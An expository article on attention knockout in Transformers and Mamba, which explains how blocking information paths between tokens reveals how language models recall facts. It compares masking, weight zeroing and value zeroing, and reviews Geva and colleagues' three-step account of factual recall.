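# Attention knockout in Transformers and Mamba: testing information paths by blocking them

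## Background: how tokens exchange information and why researchers intervene

Attention knockout is a technique for testing whether a language model relies on information that passes from one word of a text to another. A researcher blocks that path inside the model, reruns the model on the same text and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, to trace how a model recalls a fact. Other researchers have since applied it to Mamba, an architecture that moves information along a text differently. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs.

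A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (such as "Wash" in "Washington"), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. For example, Geva and colleagues use the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, the remaining words state the relation, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, "by". For simplicity, each of the five words counts as one token here. The word "by" alone isn't enough to predict "Apple", so information about "Beats Music" must reach the last position before the model can answer.

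### The residual stream and attention

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The prompt has five positions and therefore five streams, and after the last layer the model converts the stream at "by" into probabilities for the next token. (Some recent designs, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), widen the stream into several parallel copies, while most interpretability methods, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out, assume a single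 one.)

Most parts of a Transformer work on one position at a time. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which reads the stream at "Music" and writes an update back to it there, without access to the other four positions. The initial lookup and the final conversion into probabilities are also local. Only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so after "by" it would make the same prediction whatever came earlier in the text.

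An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For every position, a head computes a value vector, which holds what other positions can copy from it. The head also computes a score for each pair of positions, and turns the scores into weights in two steps. The causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever a position would read from a later one. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total for that reading position, so that the weights are never negative and add up to one, and the masked ones come out as exactly zero. What the head collects for position *i* is the weighted sum

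$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of position *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which *i* reads from *j*. A further matrix multiplication follows, and the head adds the result to the stream at *i*.

The weights form a table called the mixing matrix, with one row for each token as a reader and one column for each token as a source. In the prompt's matrix, the bottom row holds the weights with which "by" reads from all five tokens. The top row has only one non-zero entry because "Beats" is the first token and can read only from itself. Each entry is an edge, a connection from one source to one reader in one layer, and every head has its own matrix. Geva and colleagues use different terms, calling the reading position the "source" and the position it reads from the "target".

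Mamba has no attention. A Mamba layer keeps a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, which it updates at each token from left to right and uses to compute the output for that position. The last token therefore receives only what the state has retained of "Beats" after the three tokens in between. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed that this computation can be rewritten as a matrix with the same layout as an attention matrix, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* captures how token *j* influences the output at *i*. This makes it possible to apply knockout to Mamba as well. Large models also use Mamba layers, mainly because the state stays the same size during generation while the memory that attention needs grows with the text. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models with many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers. The largest,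 described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters.

### What a large weight does not show

A mixing matrix is easy to display, but a large weight in it does not establish that the prediction depends on that token. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its weight, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. A head could therefore give "Music" 70% of the weight in the row for "by" and still pass very little from "Music" to "by".

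In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT, an older Transformer that fills in missing words. They measured the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors those weights multiply. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the token's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the product stayed small. They connect this with an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator made no difference to BERT's predictions.

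Current models show the same pattern at the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the marker that opens the text, which has hardly any content. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. The weights in a row must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. One head in Gemma 7B, for instance, responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the example.

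A large contribution also doesn't necessarily matter for the answer, because later layers may not use what it adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components even erase what earlier ones wrote.

Well before attention knockout existed, researchers argued over how much attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights could often produce an equivalent prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that higher weights correspond to greater influence to some extent, but too unreliably to serve as an indicator on their own. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that such results do not fully rule out an explanatory role for attention. Most of this work studied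 classifiers, so its findings may not apply to models that generate text.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made several language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers take to be anchors for context. Attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%, yet GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model performed no differently. This result calls for caution because the change was small in absolute terms. In the Llama model, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya also did not check that the shift occurred at the longer distances where they report no effect.

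In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) found a sharper mismatch between weight and importance in a small model where visible weights set how much each layer takes from each earlier stage of the network. These weights are over depth rather than tokens, but they are just as easy to misread as measures of importance. In the MLP parts of the layers, the current state had an average weight of 0.60 and the original token vectors 0.23, but removing the token vectors did about five times as much damage to the correct answer as removing the current state. Removing another source, with a weight of roughly 0.09, made no detectable difference. The evidence comes from one model on a synthetic retrieval task, which it got right only 54% of the time.

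### Intervening on nodes and edges

A mixing matrix shows which weights occur while the model predicts "Apple", but not whether the model would still predict "Apple" if "by" could not read from "Music". Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher blocks only that connection and runs the model again. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes the field's move towards such experiments to disappointments with attention weights.

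Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the vocabulary of causal inference to this work. They point out that a researcher can run the same prompt under any number of interventions, whereas a doctor cannot give the same person drug A and drug B and compare the outcomes. In one experiment on gender bias, they gave a small GPT-2 a sentence containing "she", but set the weights of its attention heads to what they would have been if the word were "he". Changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all.

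An intervention can remove a node or an edge. A node is a component or an internal value, such as the output of one head or the vector at "Music". Removing a node affects every later computation that uses it. An edge is a connection from one node to another, and removing it blocks only that connection, so other nodes can still use the source. Attention knockout removes edges by setting entries of the mixing matrix to zero, without changing the model's parameters.

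A toy model with three tokens, "Beats", "Music" and "by", and two layers shows how much the choice matters. Let each token hold a number of points in favour of "Apple": 4 for "Beats", 6 for "Music" and none for "by". In layer 1, "Music" adds half of what "Beats" holds to its own total and reaches 8. In layer 2, "by" adds half of "Beats" and half of "Music", and ends with 6. (The toy leaves out what tokens read from themselves, and the other weights stay put when one goes to zero.)

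| Intervention | "Music" after layer 1 | "by" after layer 2 | Change at "by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | – |
| Empty "Beats" from the start | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Cut the edge from "Beats" to "by" in layer 2 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Cut the edge from "Beats" to "Music" in layer 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Empty "Music" after layer 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Emptying "Music" removes 4 points, 3 of its own and 1 that came from "Beats". Cutting the edge between "Beats" and "Music" separates these two contributions, which removing the node cannot do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a related ambiguity. One component may act on the output only through a second, or it may act directly while the second strengthens or weakens the signal. Intervening on whole components gives the same result in both cases, but intervening on single paths distinguishes them.

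The table also shows the difference between total and direct effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of a change as its effect on the output when everything downstream can respond, and the direct effect as its effect when all other values stay as they were in the original run. Emptying "Beats" has a total effect of −3. If "Music" stays at 8, the effect is −2, the same as from cutting the edge between "Beats" and "by". The other −1 comes through "Music". These parts add up to the total because every step in the toy is a sum. Real models are not linear, so their effects need not add up this way, but Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that direct and indirect effects nearly did in theirs.

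Papers on this topic use "direct" in different senses. Geva and colleagues say that information moves directly from the subject to the last token when it crosses in a single step, without stopping at another position. For McGrath and colleagues, an effect is direct only if it passes through no other component. Nothing at "Beats" can affect the prediction directly in this sense, because an attention head always lies on the path. By the same definition, the fall in probability after a knockout is a total effect of the block, because the later layers run on the altered values and may respond to them.

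Knockout can be compared with two other interventions. One is activation patching, in which the researcher saves an internal value from a run on one prompt, writes it into a run on another and observes the model's prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of copying values from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so this picks out the components that deal with it.

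Mean ablation replaces an internal value with its average over many texts. This removes what is specific to the current text but keeps what the value has in common across texts. Zero ablation replaces the value with zero, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda remark, has no special meaning inside the model. Researchers can apply either replacement to a node or an edge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tests edges this way, one at a time, to find the part of a network that performs a given task.

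## How an attention edge is blocked in a Transformer

To block "by" from reading "Beats", a researcher extends the causal mask, which already stops tokens from reading ahead. The model applies this mask by adding a table of zeros and minus infinities to each head's attention scores. Geva and colleagues also write minus infinity in the table entry for each edge they want to block. The blocked edge then gets a weight of exactly zero, just as it would if "Beats" came after "by".

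### The algorithm

The researcher first chooses the readers, the sources and a window of consecutive layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the reader might be "by", the sources "Beats" and "Music", and the window layers 20 to 28 of GPT-2. The rest is mechanical:

```
knockout(prompt, readers, sources, centre, k):
    run the model normally
    answer   = the most probable next token
    p_before = the probability of answer

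    window = the k layers around centre (fewer at the ends of the stack)
    run the model again on the same prompt, with one change:
        in every layer of the window, in every head:
            for each reader i and each source j with j <= i:
                mask[i, j] = minus infinity      # before the softmax
    p_after = the probability of answer in this second run

    return (p_after - p_before) / p_before
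```

The result is the relative change, which is −60% if the probability of "Apple" falls from 0.40 to 0.16. It cannot go below −100%, and it is positive when the block makes the answer more likely. The measure doesn't show the starting probability, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are both −50%. It also doesn't show whether "Apple" is still the most probable token. Some studies therefore count right and wrong answers instead. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks distracting pictures in a model that processes images and text, and reports the share of wrong answers that the block corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

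Geva and colleagues repeat the procedure with the window centred on each layer in turn, which gives a curve over the model's depth. They use only prompts that the model completes correctly. For GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1,209 prompts, this takes about 58,000 blocked runs for each group of sources.

Their definition mistakenly restricts the block to pairs with *r* ≤ *c*, where *r* is the reading position and *c* the position it reads from. Their causal mask already sets every entry with *c* > *r* to minus infinity, so the printed condition would cover only edges the mask already removes, plus the edge from each token to itself. The experiments block the last token from reading earlier ones, which requires *c* ≤ *r*. In the notation used here, the source *j* is never later than the reader *i*.

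The choice of readers determines how many positions the block can affect. If the only reader is the last token, "by", the block changes only the stream at that token, because no other position reads from it. Blocking "Music" from reading "Beats" changes the stream at "Music" and, through it, the stream at every later position that reads from "Music".

If only the last token's edges to the source are blocked, it can still read whatever other tokens have already copied from the source. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much one step of a model's written reasoning contributes to a later token. It removes that token's edges to the step and explicitly ignores the information the step has left in the vectors of the steps in between. *Back to the Question* blocks more of these routes in one condition, which stops every position after the last image from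 attending to the distracting images. Blocking a token's attention to itself still does not erase the token, since the residual stream carries its vector from layer to layer without attention.

Code often adds a large negative number to the score instead of minus infinity. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this on top of the causal mask, so the block only removes sources the reading position could otherwise attend to. With either version, each row must keep at least one source open. If all the scores in a row were minus infinity, the softmax would divide zero by zero. Adding the same large negative number to the score of every visible source would leave the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, and this failure would be harder to notice.

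*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes useful checks against such errors. With no edges blocked, its modified attention code matched the ordinary model's output scores on 48 items to within 0.00006 and gave the same top answer every time. Each row of attention weights also summed to one.

### What happens to the other weights

Because a row must sum to one, the weight that the blocked sources held does not disappear. It goes to the sources that remain. To see how much each one gets, let $s_{ij}$ be the score between reader *i* and source *j*, and let *B* be the set of blocked sources. Before the block, the weights and the total weight *m* on the blocked sources are

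$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad m = \sum_{j \in B} A_{ij}.$$

The block removes the terms of *B* from the denominator. These terms made up a fraction *m* of it, so the new denominator is 1 − *m* times the old one. Every source that is still open therefore has the new weight

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{(1-m)\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-m}.$$

All remaining weights grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. The factor differs between heads because each head has its own *m*. From the second layer of the window onwards, blocking has also changed the residual stream at the reader, which changes the attention scores. The formula still holds in these layers, but *m* is no longer the weight that the blocked sources had in the normal run.

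As an example, suppose that in one head "by" gives a weight of 0.5 to "Beats", 0.3 to "Music" and 0.2 to itself, and ignores the other two tokens. Let each value vector be a single number: 4 for "Beats", 1 for "Music" and 0 for "by". The head collects

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 2.3.$$

When the researcher blocks "Beats", *m* is 0.5, so the other two weights double to 0.6 and 0.4, and the head outputs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the researcher instead sets the weight on "Beats" to zero after the softmax, the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the head outputs only 0.3. Zeroing the weight removes exactly the 2.0 that "Beats" contributed to the original output, while masking lowers the output by 1.7, because it also doubles the contribution of "Music" from 0.3 to 0.6.

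Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, give the general formulas. Let $\mu_B$ be the weighted average of the blocked values and $\mu_R$ that of the remaining ones. The two interventions reduce the head's output by

$$\text{zeroing the weights: } m\,\mu_B \qquad\qquad \text{masking: } m\,(\mu_B - \mu_R).$$

In the example, $\mu_B$ is 4 and $\mu_R$ is 0.6, which again gives a drop of 2.0 for zeroing and 1.7 for masking. Masking thus measures how the blocked values differ from the rest, and anything common to all the values cancels out. If every value were larger by 10, masking "Beats" would still lower the output by 1.7, but zeroing its weight would lower it by 7.0. Masking changes the output less than zeroing does when the blocked and remaining values are similar, and more when the blocked values are close to zero and the remaining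 ones are not.

The difference also affects whole models' predictions. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the most-attended tokens in every head and layer of nine language models, and measured how many they had to keep for the loss to be close to normal. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one could reduce that number substantially, though the size of the reduction depended on the model and on how much loss they allowed.

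Some descriptions of knockout overlook this redistribution of attention weight. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a trained vector at the first position that encodes a whole passage, and blocks the other tokens from reading it. The vector attracts 20–60% of the attention in certain layers. In a head with that much weight on the vector, the block multiplies every other weight by between 1.25 and 2.5, yet the paper describes the block as leaving all other computation intact.

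### Masking, zeroing weights and zeroing values

Another option is to leave the attention weights alone and set the source's value vector to zero. Geva and colleagues cite concurrent work by Mohebbi and others from 2023 that does this, and write that it effectively has the same blocking effect as knockout. Both methods remove the blocked source's contribution, but they differ in their effect on the remaining sources, whose weights grow under masking but not under value zeroing.

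| | Masking before the softmax | Zeroing the weight after the softmax | Zeroing the value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on "Beats", "Music" and "by" | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Output (2.3 before) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| What stays fixed | The row total and the ratios between the remaining weights | Each remaining weight | All the weights |
| Readers that lose the source | Only the chosen ones | Only the chosen ones | Every reader in that head |

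Zeroing the weight and zeroing the value give the same output for a single reader in a single layer. Their effects differ when several tokens read from the source, because a head computes one value vector per position and all readers use it. In the toy model from the background section, cutting only the edge from "Beats" to "by" removes 2 points at "by", but zeroing the value of "Beats" in both layers removes 3, because "Music" loses its share as well. Value zeroing therefore resembles removing a node, at least within the chosen layers, whereas masking and weight zeroing act on single edges.

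None of the three is correct in general. After masking, a head's output is still a weighted average of value vectors, as it always is with softmax, but the remaining sources get more weight than before. Zeroing the weight removes only the source's contribution, but the row then sums to less than one, which never happens in training. The effect is less unusual than this suggests, because a row with missing weight gives the same output as a full row that puts the missing weight on a zero vector, and attention sinks have value vectors close to zero.

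### Why attention sinks are a hard case

Attention sinks, such as the marker that opens a text, absorb attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere. When a sink's value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the output, but masking it can still have a large effect because the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, 0.06 to "Music" and 0.04 to "by", with values 0, 5 and 0. Its output is 0.06 × 5 = 0.3. Masking the first token leaves a total weight of 1 − *m* = 0.1, so the other weights become ten times as large and the output rises to 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. Zeroing the first token's value would leave the output unchanged, since that value is already 0. The scaling factor grows with the weight on the sink, from 5 at a weight of 0.8 to 100 at 0.99.

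*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how an attention sink scales a head's output. If the sink's value is close to zero, the output equals the weighted average of the other values multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. Masking the sink raises that multiplier to one.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) confirm the prediction with a controlled experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. They trained a small one-head model to leave some tokens unchanged and erase the others. For tokens that were to stay unchanged, the model learned to place 99.3% of the attention weight on a dedicated first token, whose value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Zeroing that value vector left the model's error at 0.019, while masking the token raised the error to 0.144.

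Some sinks in pretrained image models responded in the same way. Others had values of ordinary length and added a shared vector to many positions, and removing one of these made a substantial difference under either intervention. A researcher therefore can't tell from the attention weights alone which kind of sink they are blocking.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared masking a sink with zeroing its value in a larger model, π0.5, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The sink is the marker that opens the input, which attracts a lot of attention and has a short value vector. The researchers first measured the immediate change in the output of the attention layers, with everything else held as in the normal run. On average, masking the marker produced a change of 5.67 and zeroing its value a change of 2.96. They then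 let the model run to the end from 15 starting situations and compared the resulting movements with the original ones. This time value zeroing had the larger effect, with a median deviation of 0.238, compared with 0.036 for masking.

| Intervention on the opening marker | Mean change in the attention output | Median change in the final movements |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 5.67 | 0.036 |
| Value zeroing | 2.96 | 0.238 |

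The local measurement is evidence against one possible explanation, that the sources that gain weight under masking make up for the marker's missing contribution. If they did, masking would have caused the smaller immediate change. Zheng and colleagues also found that the final movements depend on the marker's value being present but hardly on which situation it comes from. When they substituted the value from a different situation, the median deviation was only 0.003. The value therefore acts roughly as a constant that the rest of the network depends on. This does not explain the reversal either, because masking also removes the constant.

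The comparison covers only one robot policy and no language models. The local averages exclude rows in which a head gave the marker more than 99.99% of the weight, where the factor would exceed 10,000. These made up about half of the rows in one early layer. With the marker's value set to zero, the robot completed 140 of 250 simulated tasks instead of 107, so the larger final deviation was not a sign of damage. The result still shows that the size of the immediate disturbance is a poor guide to its effect on the output, because later layers may amplify one change and absorb another.

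This matters for factual prompts because many of them begin with the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats" is both part of the subject and the first token, so blocking the subject may also remove a sink. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually lowered the probability substantially, whichever token stood there, so they repeated their main experiment with that position left open. A researcher can also weaken the sink instead of blocking it completely. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds the logarithm of a factor η to the sink's score, which multiplies its weight by η before the row is rescaled to sum to one. If the sink's weight is 0.9 and η = 0.5, the other weights grow by a factor of 1.8, compared with ten under a full block.

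Some architectures may avoid the problem. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax, which would let all of a head's weights approach zero. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models of up to 350 million parameters with a mechanism that lets a head add nothing. When the reading position controlled this mechanism, the sink disappeared. In such a model, blocking the first token should release far less weight.

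### All heads or one

Geva and colleagues block an edge in every head of a layer at once. This tests whether the prediction depends on information passed between the two positions in that layer, but it cannot show which head carries the information. Blocking the edge in a single head can show this, but other heads may carry the same information. The prediction then hardly changes, and the blocked head looks unimportant.

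Testing heads one by one is also expensive. LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, has 1,024 heads, and an exhaustive test would need a separate computation for each head and each word of the description. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate the effects instead. They convert the residual stream at the end of the head's own layer into scores for the next token, and take the score of the word in question. Let $G_j$ be the rate at which this score rises with the weight on source *j*, and $\bar{G}$ the average of these rates over all sources, weighted by attention. The estimated drop from blocking the sources in *B* is

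$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - m}.$$

Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for the weight that moves to other sources, and the denominator is the factor derived above. In the worked example, if the score were the head's output itself, each $G_j$ would equal the value of its source and $\bar{G}$ would be 2.3. The formula would then give 0.5 × (4 − 2.3) / 0.5 = 1.7 for blocking "Beats", which matches the exact answer.

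In a real model the formula is only an approximation, because the score is not linear in the weights. It also leaves out how layers after the head's own respond. Wahba and colleagues therefore used it to select heads, then ran actual knockouts on them in six models. Blocking these heads affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

### One layer or a window

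Blocking an edge in one layer leaves it open in all the others. If "by" cannot attend to "Beats" in layer 20, it may still do so in layer 15 or 25. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they block the edge in nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

Suppose that "by" can receive all the necessary information about the subject in either layer 20 or layer 23. Blocking the edge in only one of these layers changes nothing, because the information still arrives through the other. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would therefore conclude that the edge is irrelevant. Blocking the edge across a window of layers that includes both would show that it matters.

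Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and mostly found the same pattern. The exception was the relation, where blocking wider windows made a significant difference but blocking a single layer did not. They suggest that the model processes information from the relation over several layers.

Wider windows locate the transfer of information less precisely. A nine-layer window centred on layer 24 covers layers 20 to 28, and a drop could come from any of them or from several together. Even if all the information crossed in layer 24, the curve would show a drop for every centre from 20 to 28, because each of those windows includes layer 24. A broad dip in the curve is therefore not evidence that the transfer is gradual.

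The drops also grow as the window widens. Geva and colleagues expected this, because removing more edges makes it harder for the model to relate the prompt's words to one another. A larger drop from a wider window may therefore reflect more disruption, so comparing two groups of sources fairly requires using the same window for both. Some studies skip the sweep and block one fixed band of layers. *Back to the Question*, for example, blocks layers 9 to 17 of a seven-billion-parameter model. This takes far fewer runs, but it cannot show where in the band the transfer happens.

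Blocking an edge within a window of layers, however wide, still lets information cross it in the layers before or after the window. *Progressive Cramming* therefore uses cumulative blocks in a 32-layer Llama model. Blocking an edge from the first layer up to layer *k* tests whether the layers after *k* can deliver the information on their own. Blocking it from layer *k* to the last layer tests whether enough information has already crossed before *k*. However, cumulative blocks that cover nearly all the layers cause the most disruption.

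## What blocking showed about how Transformers recall facts

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from COUNTERFACT, a dataset of factual statements for a model to complete. They used 1,199 prompts for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about as many for GPT-2 (1.5 billion). In separate runs, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject, to the other earlier tokens ("is owned" in "Beats Music is owned by"), or to itself.

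### When the subject and the relation reach the last token

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other earlier tokens lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. This order was the same in both models. The last token apparently receives information from "is owned" first and then from the subject, "Beats Music".

To check whether this depends on the wording, Geva and colleagues separated prompts that begin with the subject from those that mention it later. Subject information crossed at the same layers in both groups. The relation tokens mattered more, and over a wider range of layers, when they came before the subject. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the generally large effect of blocking the first position. When they left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from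 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% from blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, so the evidence is stronger for the order of the two transfers than for their size.

In a further experiment on GPT-2, the researchers tested which part of the subject matters by blocking every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived if the unblocked token was the last one, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if it was an earlier one. In the example, the model could still predict the answer when "by" could attend to "Music" but not "Beats". This makes sense because "Music" is the only subject token that can itself attend to the whole subject.

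### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues combined these results with other experiments into an account of how a model recalls a fact:

1. Subject enrichment: the early layers, mostly through their MLPs, add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token.
2. Relation transfer: the last token of the prompt takes in information about the relation.
3. Attribute extraction: in the upper layers, attention at the last token reads from the enriched subject and retrieves the attribute that the relation calls for.

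In the example, the stream at "Music" would build up many associations, including "Apple", "by" would receive the relation from "is owned", and attention would then retrieve "Apple" from "Music". The knockouts support only part of this account because they test whether the last token depends on a path, not what information passes along it.

| Step | What the knockouts support | What needs other evidence |
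|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | The last token depends mainly on the final subject token | This token's vector holds many attributes, and MLPs put them there |
| Relation transfer | The last token depends on the non-subject tokens at earlier layers | What it takes from them is the relation |
| Attribute extraction | The last token depends on the subject in the middle and upper layers | What crosses is the answer, and attention selects it |

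Most of the other evidence comes from vocabulary projection. This technique takes a vector from the middle of the model, converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For the subject "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 includes "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected about 1,150 tokens per subject from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, then counted how many of the top 50 tokens in the projection were in this collection. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's initial vectors in GPT-2, the share was only 4.1%. When they set the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. It fell by less than 30% when they removed the attention updates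 instead.

This supports the claim that MLPs do most of the enrichment, but the intervention removes whole components rather than edges. The outcome measured is also the share of related words in a projection, so the 88% doesn't directly measure how far the probability of "Apple" would fall. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers. They doubt that this alone explains the rise, because the share kept growing in the last layers, where the approximation is better.

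To study how the answer is extracted, the researchers projected each attention layer's update at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP updates. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject reduced the attention rate to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it to 31.5%. The knockout shows that the path matters, and the projection suggests that the answer itself comes through it. Attention still produced the answer for almost a third of the prompts when the subject was blocked, possibly because information from it had already moved to later tokens.

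Attention also seems to do more than copy the most prominent word from the subject. Geva and colleagues found that when the answer ranked first in an attention update, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's vector. Some heads may store the link between subject and answer in their own parameters. The researchers found such a head for 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. This test is also only approximate, because it applies the heads to the initial token vectors instead of the enriched ones they read when the model runs.

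### Where information travels and where it is located

In 2022, before attention knockout, Meng and colleagues studied factual recall with a method called causal tracing. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) describes its three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the prompt normally and saves the internal values. The second run adds random noise to the subject's initial vectors, which makes the correct answer less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one saved value. If the correct answer becomes likely again, the restored value contains information important to that answer.

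Causal tracing therefore tests where information is located, while knockout tests where it travels. In the toy model from the background section, "by" reads from "Beats" and "Music" in layer 2 and ends with 6 points for "Apple". If noise wipes out both subject tokens, "by" ends with 0. Restoring "Music" at the start raises "by" to 3, and restoring it after layer 1, when it also holds information from "Beats", raises "by" to 4. Causal tracing thus finds relevant information at "Music" at both depths. Blocking the edge from "Music" to "by" has no effect in layer 1, where "by" reads nothing, but removes 4 points in layer 2.

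GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs at the last subject token were important in the early and middle layers, while Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject caused the largest drop in later layers. These results are compatible because information can build up at "Music" over many layers before attention carries it to "by".

Restoring a value tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer in a damaged run, while blocking an edge tests whether an otherwise intact run can produce the answer without it. If two tokens hold the same information, restoring either one may recover the answer, but blocking attention to either one alone may do no harm.

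### Other languages and models

Fierro and colleagues tested whether the account holds for multilingual models. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same general design as GPT-2, and mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates the answer with another (the decoder). In mT5, they blocked attention from the decoder's last token to the encoder. Each window covered 18% of the layers, or six in XGLM, seven in EuroLLM and four in mT5. As in the original study, they used only facts that the model recalled correctly, and the number of these ranged from 2,332 for EuroLLM in English to 6 for XGLM in Japanese. They left out languages with too few examples.

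As in GPT-2, the last token in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 depended on the subject mostly in the later layers, and this held across languages. Blocking the non-subject tokens hurt XGLM most in the early layers but still had an effect through the final ones. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the late layers. Relation information therefore did not clearly reach the last token before subject information did, whereas in GPT-2 it had.

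Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot determine the path of the relation, because blocking the non-subject tokens also removes other information they carry, such as which language the answer should be in. To separate these kinds of information, they used activation patching. They took the last token's vector from a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and inserted it at the same layer in a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model then answers "Berlin", the inserted vector held the relation "capital of" but not yet the answer "Paris".

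Such answers did occur in the middle layers. Further pairs of prompts in different languages showed that, in XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token takes in the relation first and then the output language, just before the model retrieves the answer. This supports the order in the three-step account, even though the knockout curves did not. However, the third step needs qualifying for these two models. Attention dominated retrieval in English, but in most languages MLPs also retrieved the answer, often without attention having done so earlier.

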